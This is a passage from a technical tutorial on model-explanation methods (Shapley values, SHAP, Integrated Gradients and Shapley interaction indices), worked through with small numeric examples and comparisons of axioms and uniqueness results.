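A pair needs only five averages, however many other inputs there are, because we can draw all the others together. MacLeod and colleagues say that anyone could compute second-order interactions today. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so computing the interactions for all of them is a lot of work but feasible.

Larger groups are much harder. Writing out the recursion gives one average for every choice of inputs to resample and every way to sort those inputs into blocks drawn together. An average with k blocks has the coefficient (−1)^k · k!, which is why E_1|2 f appears twice in the formula for pairs. Ordinary cumulants follow a similar formula with (k − 1)!, which appears in *A scaling limit of the parabolic Anderson model with exclusion interaction* (2021). The number of averages grows quickly:

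| Inputs in the group | Averages, generalized Wick | Averages, inclusion–exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 |
| 10 | 678,570 | 1,024 |

Sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. For ten inputs, the average with all ten drawn separately has a coefficient of 10!, or about 3.6 million, so an error of one millionth in that average changes the interaction by about 3.6.

MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that takes less computation. It compares the effect of removing a set of heads together with the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. If the two differ, some of the heads interact, but the check doesn't identify which ones. Gong and colleagues use a more targeted version that measures how much the effect of removing one head grows once a chosen set is gone. Before they reduce it to a single score, this growth equals the sum of all interactions, of every order,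 between the head and members of the set. The measurement takes two runs of the model per head on each prompt, plus two shared runs. Ranking heads by this growth identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.67.

Other recent work on model parts also uses different decompositions. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures interactions between attention heads in an image classifier, using contributions of all orders that add up to the output. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies functional ANOVA to a language model's internal activations on prompts with three variables. The prompts cover every combination of the variables' values equally, so the variables are independent and the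 generalized Wick decomposition would give the same components.

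## One score per input: Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

A full decomposition of a model with 10 inputs has 1,024 components, but many people who ask for an explanation want only 10 numbers, one per input. The Shapley value scores each input by adding its main effect and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, and it is the basis of SHAP, one of the most popular explanation methods in machine learning. Integrated Gradients, an alternative for differentiable models such as neural networks, also produces one score per input but divides some interactions unequally.

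### Four axioms for dividing a total

In the three-player game from the first section, the players earn 1, 2 and 4 alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 3, 5 and 7, and the full team earns 8. A simple way to score a player is to average the earnings of all teams that include that player. Gevaert and Saeys calculate these averages as 4.25, 5 and 6 and point out two problems. The scores add up to 15.25, almost twice what the full team earns. And if every team with player 2 earns 3 more, player 1's score rises from 4.25 to 5.75, although player 1 still adds 1 to every team.

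Four axioms rule out such results:

1. Efficiency: the scores add up to what the full team earns, minus v(∅).
2. Null player: a player who never changes any team's earnings gets 0.
3. Symmetry: if two players always add the same amount to any team that has neither of them, they get the same score.
4. Additivity: if we add two games together, each player's score is the sum of that player's scores in the two games.

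Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four. Let the players arrive one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders. With n players, this gives

φ_i = Σ_{S without i} |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S arrive before i. For the three-player game, the six orders are:

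| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The dividends of this game were 1, 2 and 4 for the individual players and 1 for the pair of players 2 and 3. The Shapley values add half of the pair's dividend to the individual dividends of players 2 and 3, which gives 1, 2.5 and 4.5 for the three players.

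### Why only one rule satisfies the axioms

Gevaert and Saeys present a version of the proof, based on work by Dubey from 1975, that starts with very simple games. For a group R of players, the unanimity game u_R assigns 1 to every team that includes all of R and 0 to every other team. The next step is to multiply these values by a number c and consider what the axioms allow.

A player outside R never changes a team's earnings and so gets 0. Any two players in R are interchangeable: if a team has neither, adding just one of them leaves it earning nothing, because the other is still missing. By symmetry, all members of R get the same score. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to c, so each member of R gets c/|R|.

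Every game is a sum of unanimity games. A team's earnings equal the sum of the dividends of all groups inside it, so if m(R) is the dividend of R,

v = v(∅) + Σ_{R ≠ ∅} m(R) · u_R

The constant v(∅) contributes nothing to anyone's score. Additivity then determines the rest:

φ_i = Σ_{R containing i} m(R) / |R|

So the only possible rule splits each group's dividend equally among its members. This rule satisfies the axioms. The shares add up to the total, and a null player gets nothing because it belongs only to groups with a dividend of zero. Interchangeable players get equal scores because they belong to matching groups with equal dividends. Adding two games adds their dividends, and therefore their scores. Averaging over orders of arrival gives the same scores, because in a unanimity game the last member of R to arrive adds the whole value, and each member is last equally often.

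For a model with two inputs, the formula is short:

φ_1 = f_1 + f_12/2 and φ_2 = f_2 + f_12/2

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. The inputs are the players, and v(T) is the expected output when we know only the inputs in T. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

An exact calculation for an arbitrary model needs v for all 2^d groups of inputs, which is more than a billion groups for 30 inputs. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP for arbitrary models, uses a regression instead. It looks for scores that bring

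v(∅) + Σ_{i in T} φ_i

as close as possible to v(T). The squared error for a group of size k has the weight (d − 1) / [C(d,k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d,k) is the number of groups of that size, and the match must be exact for the empty and the full group. If the regression includes every group, its solution is the Shapley value, as van Batenburg proves in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025). In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the groups.

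The regression also shows that the scores leave out how the inputs interact. In the running example, f = x1x2 with baseline (0,0), v is 1 for both symptoms together and 0 otherwise. Each symptom's score is 0.5, so the fitted sum predicts 0.5 for a patient with one symptom, but the model outputs 0.

Lundberg and Lee also claimed their own uniqueness theorem, which assumes three properties. The scores add up to the prediction, missing inputs get 0, and an input's score does not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or rises. They argued that the last property, consistency, implies symmetry. Van Batenburg disproves this with a rule that removes the inputs one at a time in a fixed order and scores each input by the resulting drop in output. Suppose the output is 0 without any inputs, 1 with either input alone and 3 with both. Removing the first input lowers the output from 3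 to 1, and removing the second lowers it from 1 to 0, so the scores are 2 and 1 even though the inputs are interchangeable. This rule has all three properties, so the theorem also needs symmetry, as Young's 1985 theorem for games does.

### One model, several games

Shapley's theorem guarantees one set of scores per game. A model only becomes a game once we choose a removal rule, and the earlier sections derived six games for the same prediction. At (1,1), where the output is 1, their Shapley values are:

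| How the game treats absent inputs | v(∅) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Averaging as if inputs were independent | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Marginal rule (partial dependence) | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Conditional rule | 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.233 |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Generalized Wick | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms. The marginal scores are also averages over baselines, as Herren and Hahn show for SHAP in general. If we draw the baseline at random from the population, it is (0,0) with probability 0.3, which gives x1 a score of 0.5, and (0,1) with probability 0.2, which gives x1 a score of 1. The other two baselines already have symptom 1, so x1 scores 0. The average score for x1 is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35.

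The marginal rule and the generalized Wick decomposition have different components, but they give the same scores for every model with two inputs. Compared with the marginal rule, the Wick decomposition adds K to each main effect and subtracts 2K from the interaction. Each input's half of the interaction therefore falls by K, which cancels the K added to its main effect.

The scores can also be similar under two rules that give interactions of opposite sign. The interaction between the symptoms is 0.3 under the marginal rule, which indicates cooperation, and −0.067 under the conditional rule, which indicates redundancy. But the scores of x1 under the two rules differ by less than 0.02.

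The axioms also mean something different for a model than for a game. The formula x1x2 is symmetric in its inputs and the patient has both symptoms, but the two scores are equal only in the first row. They differ in the other rows because the symptoms are not equally common. Gevaert and Saeys give a simpler case. For f = x1 + x2 at a point where both inputs have the same value, the scores are unequal if the inputs' baseline values differ. They therefore propose functional axioms, which apply to the model itself. For example, functional symmetry requires that inputs with the same role in the model and the same value get the same score.

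The null player axiom has a similar gap. Take again the model f = x1 with standard normal inputs and correlation ρ. At the point (0,1), the conditional rule gives v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 0, v({2}) = ρ and v({1,2}) = 0. The score of x2 is therefore

½ · [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1,2}) − v({1})] = ρ/2

and the score of x1 is −ρ/2. With a correlation of 0.8, the unused input gets +0.4 and the input that determines the output gets −0.4. Gevaert and Saeys use this example too, but print a minus sign for x2. The null player axiom still holds, because x2 isn't a null player in this game: knowing that x2 is 1 raises our estimate of the output from 0 to ρ. The marginal rule gives both inputs a score of 0.

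### Explaining the model or the data

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) showed that different games produce "many Shapley values". Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argued that neither of the two main games is satisfactory. They also pointed out that SHAP uses both games, with the conditional rule in its definition and the marginal rule in KernelSHAP.

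Giving credit to an unused input can be useful. A lender's model might not use ethnicity directly but rely on a neighborhood code that closely tracks it. A conditional score for ethnicity can reveal this, whereas a marginal score is always zero. But Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical for an input to get credit when changing it cannot change the output.

The conditional rule also makes the scores depend on which columns we include. Suppose we add x3, an exact copy of x2, to the running example. The conditional game treats x2 and x3 as interchangeable, so each scores 0.122. Before we added x3, x2 scored 0.233. The score of x1 also falls, from 0.367 to 0.356, although the model makes the same predictions. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results, depending on whether they include a harmless column that perfectly matches a protected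 one.

Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed using causal knowledge to handle such copies. If x2 causes x3, we average only over orders in which x2 arrives before x3, which gives up the symmetry axiom. The copy then adds nothing in any order and gets 0. Kumar and colleagues say that the other inputs regain the scores they had without the copy, but this isn't true if all the remaining orders count equally. Averaging the three orders with x2 before x3 gives x1 a score of 0.356 and x2 0.244.

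The conditional rule is also hard to estimate, because it requires the distribution of the absent inputs given every possible group of known ones. The marginal rule avoids this problem but evaluates the model on impossible cases, such as the cars with two colors.

A model can be built to hide discrimination from KernelSHAP, which generates artificial cases to compute its explanations. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones. KernelSHAP's explanations made these models look fair.

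In a reply that Herren and Hahn summarize, Chen and co-authors defended the general approach and left it to users to decide which Shapley value suits their problem. The choice depends on whether we want to explain the model or the data. An example from the section on correlated inputs shows the difference. No patient has symptom 1 without symptom 2, so the models x1x2 and x1 agree on every patient. Their scores at (1,1) are:

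| Rule | Scores for the model x1x2 | Scores for the model x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.393, 0.107 | 0.393, 0.107 |

Someone who wants to know what the program computes needs the first row, because it distinguishes the two formulas. The second row does not distinguish them, which is fine for someone who wants to know what can be inferred about the prediction from the symptoms in this population.

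*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if two models never differ by more than ε on cases that can occur, their conditional scores never differ by more than 2ε. The marginal rule has no such guarantee, as the first row shows. The attack by Slack and co-authors exploits this by changing the model only on inputs that never occur in real data.

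Chen and co-authors settle which game to use for which question, but practical problems remain. A user who chooses to explain the model must still accept outputs for impossible inputs, and one who chooses to explain the data must still estimate the conditional distributions and decide which columns to include.

### Effects that cancel or look the same

With 10 inputs, the Shapley value compresses 1,023 dividends into 10 scores, so very different models can have the same scores. Here are three models at the point (1,1) with baseline (0,0):

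| Model | Main effects | Interaction | Scores | Output if we remove x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| x1 OR x2 | 1 and 1 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first model needs both inputs, the second needs only one and the third adds them up. Someone with only the scores can't tell which model produced them or what would happen if one input changed.

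A main effect can also cancel an input's share of an interaction completely. Suppose a drug improves a patient's outcome by 1 point, but worsens it by 1 point in patients with a certain genetic marker. The marker has no effect without the drug. If x1 is the drug and x2 the marker, the model is

f = x1 − 2x1x2

For a patient with both, and a baseline with neither, the main effects are 1 for the drug and 0 for the marker, and the interaction is −2. The drug's score is 1 − 1 = 0 and the marker's is 0 − 1 = −1. These scores attribute the entire bad outcome to the marker and make the drug look irrelevant, although stopping the drug would raise the outcome from −1 to 0. The drug's score is zero because it averages the drug's effect when added before the marker, which is 1, with its effect when added after, which is −1.

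Two inputs can both score zero even when changing either one would flip the output. This happens for the XOR function from the previous section at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), because each main effect is 1 and the interaction is −2.

Removing the baseline doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of independent inputs that each average zero. Only the full group has a nonzero dividend, and Shapley values split it equally, so all inputs get the same score whatever their values. With two inputs, values of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1 and scores of 0.5 each, even though 10 is far from the average and 0.1 is close to it.

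Even when a model has no interactions, people can't tell from an input's score which way to change it. Kumar and colleagues use the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is a standard normal variable. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the score of x is +2. A person at x = 1 might conclude that a higher x would raise the output, but any change from x = 1 lowers it.

The comparison behind the score can also be artificial. People often explain an event by contrasting it with another, and the scores similarly explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average. But in the running example the average is 0.4, which the model never outputs for any patient.

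User studies suggest that these concerns matter in practice. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey by Kaur and co-authors in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP measures but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite an experiment by Weerts and co-authors that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

### Other axioms, other unique scores

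Other rules besides the Shapley value are also unique under their own lists of axioms. Of the Shapley axioms, additivity has the weakest justification, because adding two games has no obvious meaning when we want to explain one model. Without it, we could give null players nothing and divide the total equally among everyone else. For the model 3x1 + x2 at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), that rule gives each input 2, whereas the Shapley value gives them 3 and 1. So additivity makes the scores reflect the sizes of the effects. It is also useful for models that are sums, such as tree ensembles, because we can compute the scores for each tree and add them.

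Replacing efficiency leads to the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contribution over all groups of other players with equal weight. For x1x2x3 at (1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros, each input contributes 1 to one of the four groups of other inputs, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4, compared with a Shapley value of 1/3. The Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4, but merging two inputs preserves their combined score. If we treat x1 and x2 as one input, its Banzhaf value is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, down from a combined 2/3 before merging. According to Gevaert and Saeys, the Banzhaf value is the only rule with this merging property among those that average a player's contributions with weights depending only on group size.

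A rule from 2026 adds a limit on computation to the axioms. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, use only the empty group, the single inputs, the groups that lack one input, and the full group. That makes 2n + 2 values of v for n inputs, or 62 for 30 inputs. The method has two steps:

1. For each input, average what it adds to the empty group and what it adds to the group of all other inputs.
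2. Add up these averages, compare the sum with the total to be divided, and share the difference equally among all inputs that added something in at least one of the two cases.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms when there are four or more inputs. The first two are efficiency and the null player axiom. The third requires equal sharing of pairwise dividends in games without larger interactions, and the fourth restricts how the difference between two players' scores can vary from game to game. The Shapley value satisfies these four but not the fifth, which allows the scores to depend on at most 2n + 2 values of v. With three inputs, 2n + 2 equals 8, the total number of groups, so the limit has no effect and the rule is no longer unique.

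ESENSC equals the Shapley value for every game without interactions above pairs, but the two can differ when there are larger interactions. Take the model x1x2x3 + x4 at (1,1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros. ESENSC first gives 1/2 to each of the first three inputs and 1 to x4, which adds up to 2.5. The scores must add up to 2, so it then subtracts 0.125 from each. The final scores are 0.375 for each of the first three inputs and 0.875 for x4, while the Shapley values are 1/3 and 1. So x4 loses 0.125 because of an interaction it has no part in, even though it adds exactly 1 to every group. The null player axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to inputs that add nothing.

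Hiraki and colleagues tested ESENSC on neural networks and boosted trees that predict California housing prices. Its scores and rankings were close to those of exact SHAP, and closer than KernelSHAP's were. This suggests that large high-order interactions didn't matter much for these models. ESENSC could do worse on models where they matter more, and Hiraki and colleagues warn that it may miss interactions that appear only in groups of intermediate size.

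When a model has several outputs, the original axioms require the scores for each output to depend only on that output, as Biccari and colleagues prove. This holds even if the outputs are related, as in a model that predicts a patient's age and metabolic risk together. It follows from the proof by unanimity games. If c is now a list of payments, one per output, the axioms still give each member of R the share c/|R|, so a member's score for one output doesn't depend on the payments for the others. For anyone who wants a score that combines the outputs, Biccari and colleagues suggest relaxing additivity or efficiency, or ranking the outputs by importance.

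### Integrated Gradients

For a function with continuous inputs, we can also follow the output as the inputs change gradually from the baseline z to the point x. Integrated Gradients moves all inputs at once along a straight line. At every step, it credits each input with the slope of the function in that input times the input's small change:

IG_i = (x_i − z_i) · ∫_0^1 ∂f/∂x_i (z + t(x − z)) dt

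Aumann and Shapley developed the idea in game theory in 1974, and Sundararajan and co-authors applied it to neural networks in 2017. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(z), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the inputs' contributions at each step along the line add up to the change in output during that step, and these changes add up to f(x) − f(z).

Slopes at a single point don't have this property. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a company that buys goods abroad. Its spending is the product of the amount, the unit price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final point attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, which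 add up to 130.5. Integrated Gradients attributes 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

With the old figures as the baseline, the Shapley values for this example equal the Integrated Gradients scores. The two methods give different scores for x1 · x2² at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where x1 and x2 both equal t as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope in x1 is x2² = t², which integrates to 1/3, and the slope in x2 is 2x1x2 = 2t², which integrates to 2/3. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the output is zero unless both inputs are present.

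With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients splits any product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x1 · x2², x1 gets 1/3 of the output and x2 gets 2/3. If all exponents are 1, the shares are equal and match the Shapley values.

The Shapley value also corresponds to moving from the baseline to the point, but one input at a time. If x1 changes first, the output stays at 0 until x2 changes, so x2 gets the entire increase of 1. If x2 changes first, x1 gets it. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2.

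The straight line used by Integrated Gradients passes through points that may not represent any real case. If x1 and x2 are symptoms that can only be absent (0) or present (1), x1x2 and x1 · x2² give the same output for every possible patient. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value with baseline (0,0) gives scores of 1/2 and 1/2 under both models. Integrated Gradients gives 1/2 and 1/2 for the first model but 1/3 and 2/3 for the second, because the formulas differ at points on the line between (0,0) and (1,1).

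### When Integrated Gradients is unique

Sun and Sundararajan identify the functions for which a uniqueness theorem holds. They use five axioms in addition to completeness:

1. An input the function doesn't depend on gets 0.
2. The scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores.
3. An input that increases, in a function that never falls as this input rises, can't get a negative score.
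4. Changing an input's unit or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the scores.
5. Relabeling the inputs doesn't change the scores.

Exactly one method satisfies these five axioms for functions that are the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which each input appears at most once, such as x1x2 + 3x1x2x3. An additive function is a sum of functions that each depend on a single input and can have any shape. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfy all five axioms, so they give the same scores for these functions.

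Uniqueness fails outside this class. For the function x1 · x2², for example, both methods satisfy the axioms but give different scores. Trained neural networks rarely have the required form, so these five axioms don't single out Integrated Gradients for them.

The axioms narrow the choice. Any route from z to x along which no input reverses direction defines a path method. For each input, the method multiplies the slope by each small change in that input along the route and adds up the products. In the related problem of sharing costs, the first two axioms leave essentially only path methods and their averages. Sun and Sundararajan suspect that the same holds for attribution. Choosing between the straight line and the other routes requires another criterion.

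One argument for the straight line applies to the hidden layers of neural networks. Each column of a table has its own meaning, but a hidden layer's activations form a vector that we can describe with many different sets of axes. It seems reasonable to require a method to follow the same path whichever axes we choose. We can choose axes so that the baseline and the actual activation differ along only one of them. On every other axis, the path has to start and end at the same value without reversing direction, so it can't move along those axes at all and must be the straight line.

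This argument is much weaker for ordinary inputs, since few people would want to replace age and blood pressure with mixtures of the two. It also doesn't determine the baseline. Zero and the average activation are both common choices, but each can cause problems between layers. For example, one layer's average activation usually doesn't produce the next layer's average, so the scores from the two layers may not add up consistently.

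Critics also question the use of slopes near the baseline. Suppose the output equals x up to x = 1 and 1 after that. At x = 2 with baseline 0, Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1, all of it from the part of the line below x = 1. This score correctly explains the difference between the output at x = 2 and the output at the baseline. But someone who wants to know how the network behaves near x = 2, where small changes have no effect, may not care about those slopes.

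A more basic objection is that scores don't need to add up to the output at all. Defenders of completeness reply that it puts scores on a fixed scale, without which they would hardly count as shares of anything. But when inputs interact, scores that satisfy completeness may not match the effect of removing each input alone. In the OR example, removing either input alone changes nothing and removing both changes the output by 1. To make the scores add up to 1 while treating the inputs equally, a method has to give each 0.5.

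Summarizing scores across many examples can also break completeness. If a connection between two hidden features has a score of 1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half, its average score is 0 even though it matters on every example. Its root mean square is 1, which keeps the connection visible, but root-mean-square scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

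## Scores for interactions: four extensions of the Shapley value

The Shapley value gives x1x2 and x1 OR x2 the same scores because it divides every interaction among the scores of single inputs. A full list of dividends would distinguish the two models, but with 10 inputs it has 1,023 entries. Interaction indices are a compromise that scores every group up to a chosen size k, called the order limit. With 10 inputs and k = 2, they give 10 scores for single inputs and 45 for pairs.

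If we limit the size of the interactions we score, we have to decide what to do with the larger ones. Suppose three inputs interact, but we score only single inputs and pairs. If we leave out the triple's dividend, the scores no longer add up to the output. Otherwise, we have to divide it among the pairs and single inputs, and there are many ways to do that.

### Why the Shapley axioms no longer settle the scores

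For example, a model with four binary inputs might output 1 when all four are present and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zeros, the only nonzero dividend is 1, for the group of all four inputs. An order-2 explanation has to spread this 1 over the four single inputs and six pairs.

The Shapley axioms extend naturally to groups. By symmetry, every single input gets the same score a and every pair gets the same score b. Efficiency now requires all these scores together to add up to the output minus v(∅):

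4a + 6b = 1

With k = 1, the equation would be 4a = 1, which gives the Shapley value of 1/4. With k = 2, there is one equation for two unknowns. The null player axiom doesn't help, because all four inputs matter, and additivity only carries a choice over to other games. The standard axioms are therefore not enough once k exceeds 1, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) stress in *Faith-Shap*, and a unique index needs a further condition. The axioms don't even guarantee that an interaction within the limit gets a nonzero score. For x1x2, they allow 1/2 for each input and 0 for the pair.

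### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, wanted to measure how much players gain or lose by cooperating. For players i and j, they start from the expression

Δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

which is the interaction of i and j when the players in T are already there. For a larger group S, Δ_S v(T) is the corresponding inclusion–exclusion sum. The index averages it over all groups T of other players. With d players,

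I(S) = Σ_T |T|! (d − |T| − |S|)! / (d − |S| + 1)! · Δ_S v(T)

In terms of dividends, this becomes much simpler:

I(S) = Σ_{R ⊇ S} m(R) / (|R| − |S| + 1)

Grabisch and Roubens prove that only this index equals the Shapley value for single players and satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom, linearity (additivity plus scaling) and a recursive axiom. For a pair of players i and j, the recursive axiom sets the score to i's score when j is always present, minus i's score when j is absent. In the four-key example, if key 2 is always present, three keys remain and key 1 has a Shapley value of 1/3. Without key 2 the safe never opens, so key 1 scores 0 and the pair scores 1/3. Repeating this step gives the scores for triples and larger groups, so the Shapley value determines all the other scores.

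The index does not satisfy efficiency. The four single scores of 1/4 add up to 1, and the six pairs add another 2, for a total of 3. For a product of n inputs, the pairs alone add up to n/2 (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*). The scores are therefore not shares of the output, though they can still indicate how strongly inputs interact.

### Shapley-Taylor

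Dhamdhere and colleagues drop the recursive axiom, restore efficiency and add an interaction distribution axiom. It applies to unanimity games, in which a team earns something only if it includes all of a group R. In such a game, every subgroup of R that is smaller than both R and the order limit must score 0. The resulting index is

- I(S) = m(S) if |S| < k
- I(S) = Σ_{R ⊇ S} m(R) / C(|R|, k) if |S| = k

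where C(|R|, k) is the number of subgroups of size k in R.

The uniqueness proof is short. If R has more than k members, the new axiom and the null player axiom allow only subgroups of R of size k to have nonzero scores. These scores are equal by symmetry and add up to 1 by efficiency. If R has at most k members, R itself gets a score of 1. Linearity extends the result to all games.

In the four-key example, single keys score 0 and each pair scores 1/C(4,2) = 1/6, so the scores add up to 1. We get the same scores if the keys arrive in random order and the last two get the credit as a pair, because each of the six pairs comes last equally often.

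### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues extend the regression behind KernelSHAP by adding a term for every larger group up to the size limit. The prediction for T is then v(∅) plus the scores of all the groups inside T. They call an index faithful if it solves such a regression for some choice of weights.

Exactly one faithful index satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null player axiom and efficiency, and it uses the same weights as KernelSHAP. Writing s for the size of S and r for the size of R, its scores are

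I(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · s/(k+s) · C(k,s) · Σ_R C(r−1, k) / C(r+k−1, k+s) · m(R)

where the sum runs over the groups R that contain S and have more than k members. In the example, r = 4 and k = 2:

- Single keys: −(1/3) · 2 · 3/10 = −0.2
- Pairs: (1/2) · 1 · 3/5 = 0.3

The total is 4 × (−0.2) + 6 × 0.3 = 1.

### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups and correct the smaller ones until the total is right. The n in the name is the order limit. At order 2, pairs keep their score I(S), and each single input gives up half the score of every pair it belongs to:

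1/4 − ½ · (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = −1/4

The total is 4 × (−1/4) + 6 × 1/3 = 1. For any order limit k, the formula is

Φ(S) = Σ_R B_|R| · I(S ∪ R)

where R runs over the groups outside S, including the empty one, for which S ∪ R has at most k members. The coefficients are the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on.

Efficiency determines these coefficients. When the limit rises to 2, each pair's score enters the total once for the pair and once for each member, with weight B_1 for the members. So 1 + 2B_1 = 0, which gives B_1 = −1/2. When the limit rises to 3, each triple's score enters once for the triple, three times for its pairs with weight B_1, and three times for its single inputs with weight B_2. So 1 + 3B_1 + 3B_2 = 0, which gives B_2 = 1/6. This makes the correction unique, but Bordt and von Luxburg don't derive n-Shapley values from a list of axioms.

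The definition above is correct, but they also print a formula for computing the scores directly from the dividends, and one of its binomial coefficients is wrong. In the example, this formula would give single keys a score of 1/12 and a total of 7/3.

Order-2 n-Shapley values are commonly used under another name, SHAP interaction values, which *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) applies to tree ensembles. That method reports them as a matrix and splits each pair's score equally between two cells, so a single off-diagonal cell shows only half the score. For the four keys, the diagonal entries are −1/4 and all others are 1/6, and each row adds up to the key's Shapley value of 1/4.

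| Index | Single keys | Pairs | Total | What makes it unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 | Recursive axiom, no efficiency |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 | Interaction distribution axiom |
| Faith-Shap | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | Best weighted fit |
| n-Shapley | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | Correction to restore efficiency |

All four methods score a pair by averaging its interaction over values of p, the probability that each of the other two keys is present. For a given p, the pair's average interaction is p², because the pair opens the safe only if both other keys are there. The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values weight all p from 0 to 1 equally, which gives 1/3. Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − p), which emphasizes cases with few other keys present and gives 1/6. Faith-Shap uses 6p(1 − p), which emphasizes cases with about half of them present and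 gives 0.3.

### What a negative score for a single input means

Adding a key never lowers the output, whichever other keys are present. A score of −0.25 is negative because of the order limit, not because the key makes the safe less likely to open.

Since all keys have the same role, an order-2 explanation predicts the output from the number of keys present, t. The prediction is a·t + b·t(t − 1)/2, a parabola:

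| Keys present | True output | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.1 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No parabola can match the true output, which stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. A curve that starts below zero can stay closer to 0 at three keys. Shapley-Taylor is exact for one key but predicts an output of 0.5 instead of 0 for three.

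The negative scores therefore make sense as coefficients of a fitted curve, but the scores can't be interpreted one at a time, and they change when the limit changes. When the limit rises from order 2 to order 3, the n-Shapley score of a pair goes from 1/3 to −1/6 and that of a single key from −1/4 to 0. With Faith-Shap, pairs go from 0.3 to −0.2 and single keys from −0.2 to 0.05. All three efficient indices give the full group 1 and everything else 0 only at order 4.

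The problem also arises for inputs that have a clear effect of their own. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. Shapley-Taylor gives each input 1 and each pair c/3. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give each pair c/2, which leaves 1 − c/6 for each input. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3, but then the scores don't sum to the total change in output, 3 + c.) If c is greater than 6, each input has a negative score even though adding it always raises the output by at least 1.

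Shapley-Taylor avoids these negative scores because it ignores the effect a single input has when other inputs are present, which can also mislead. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people share a task that needs at least two of them, so one person alone earns nothing. A team of two or more earns 1 per member, minus 0.1 for every pair, because some pairs don't get along.

| Index | Each person | Each pair |
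|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.10 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 |
| n-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 |

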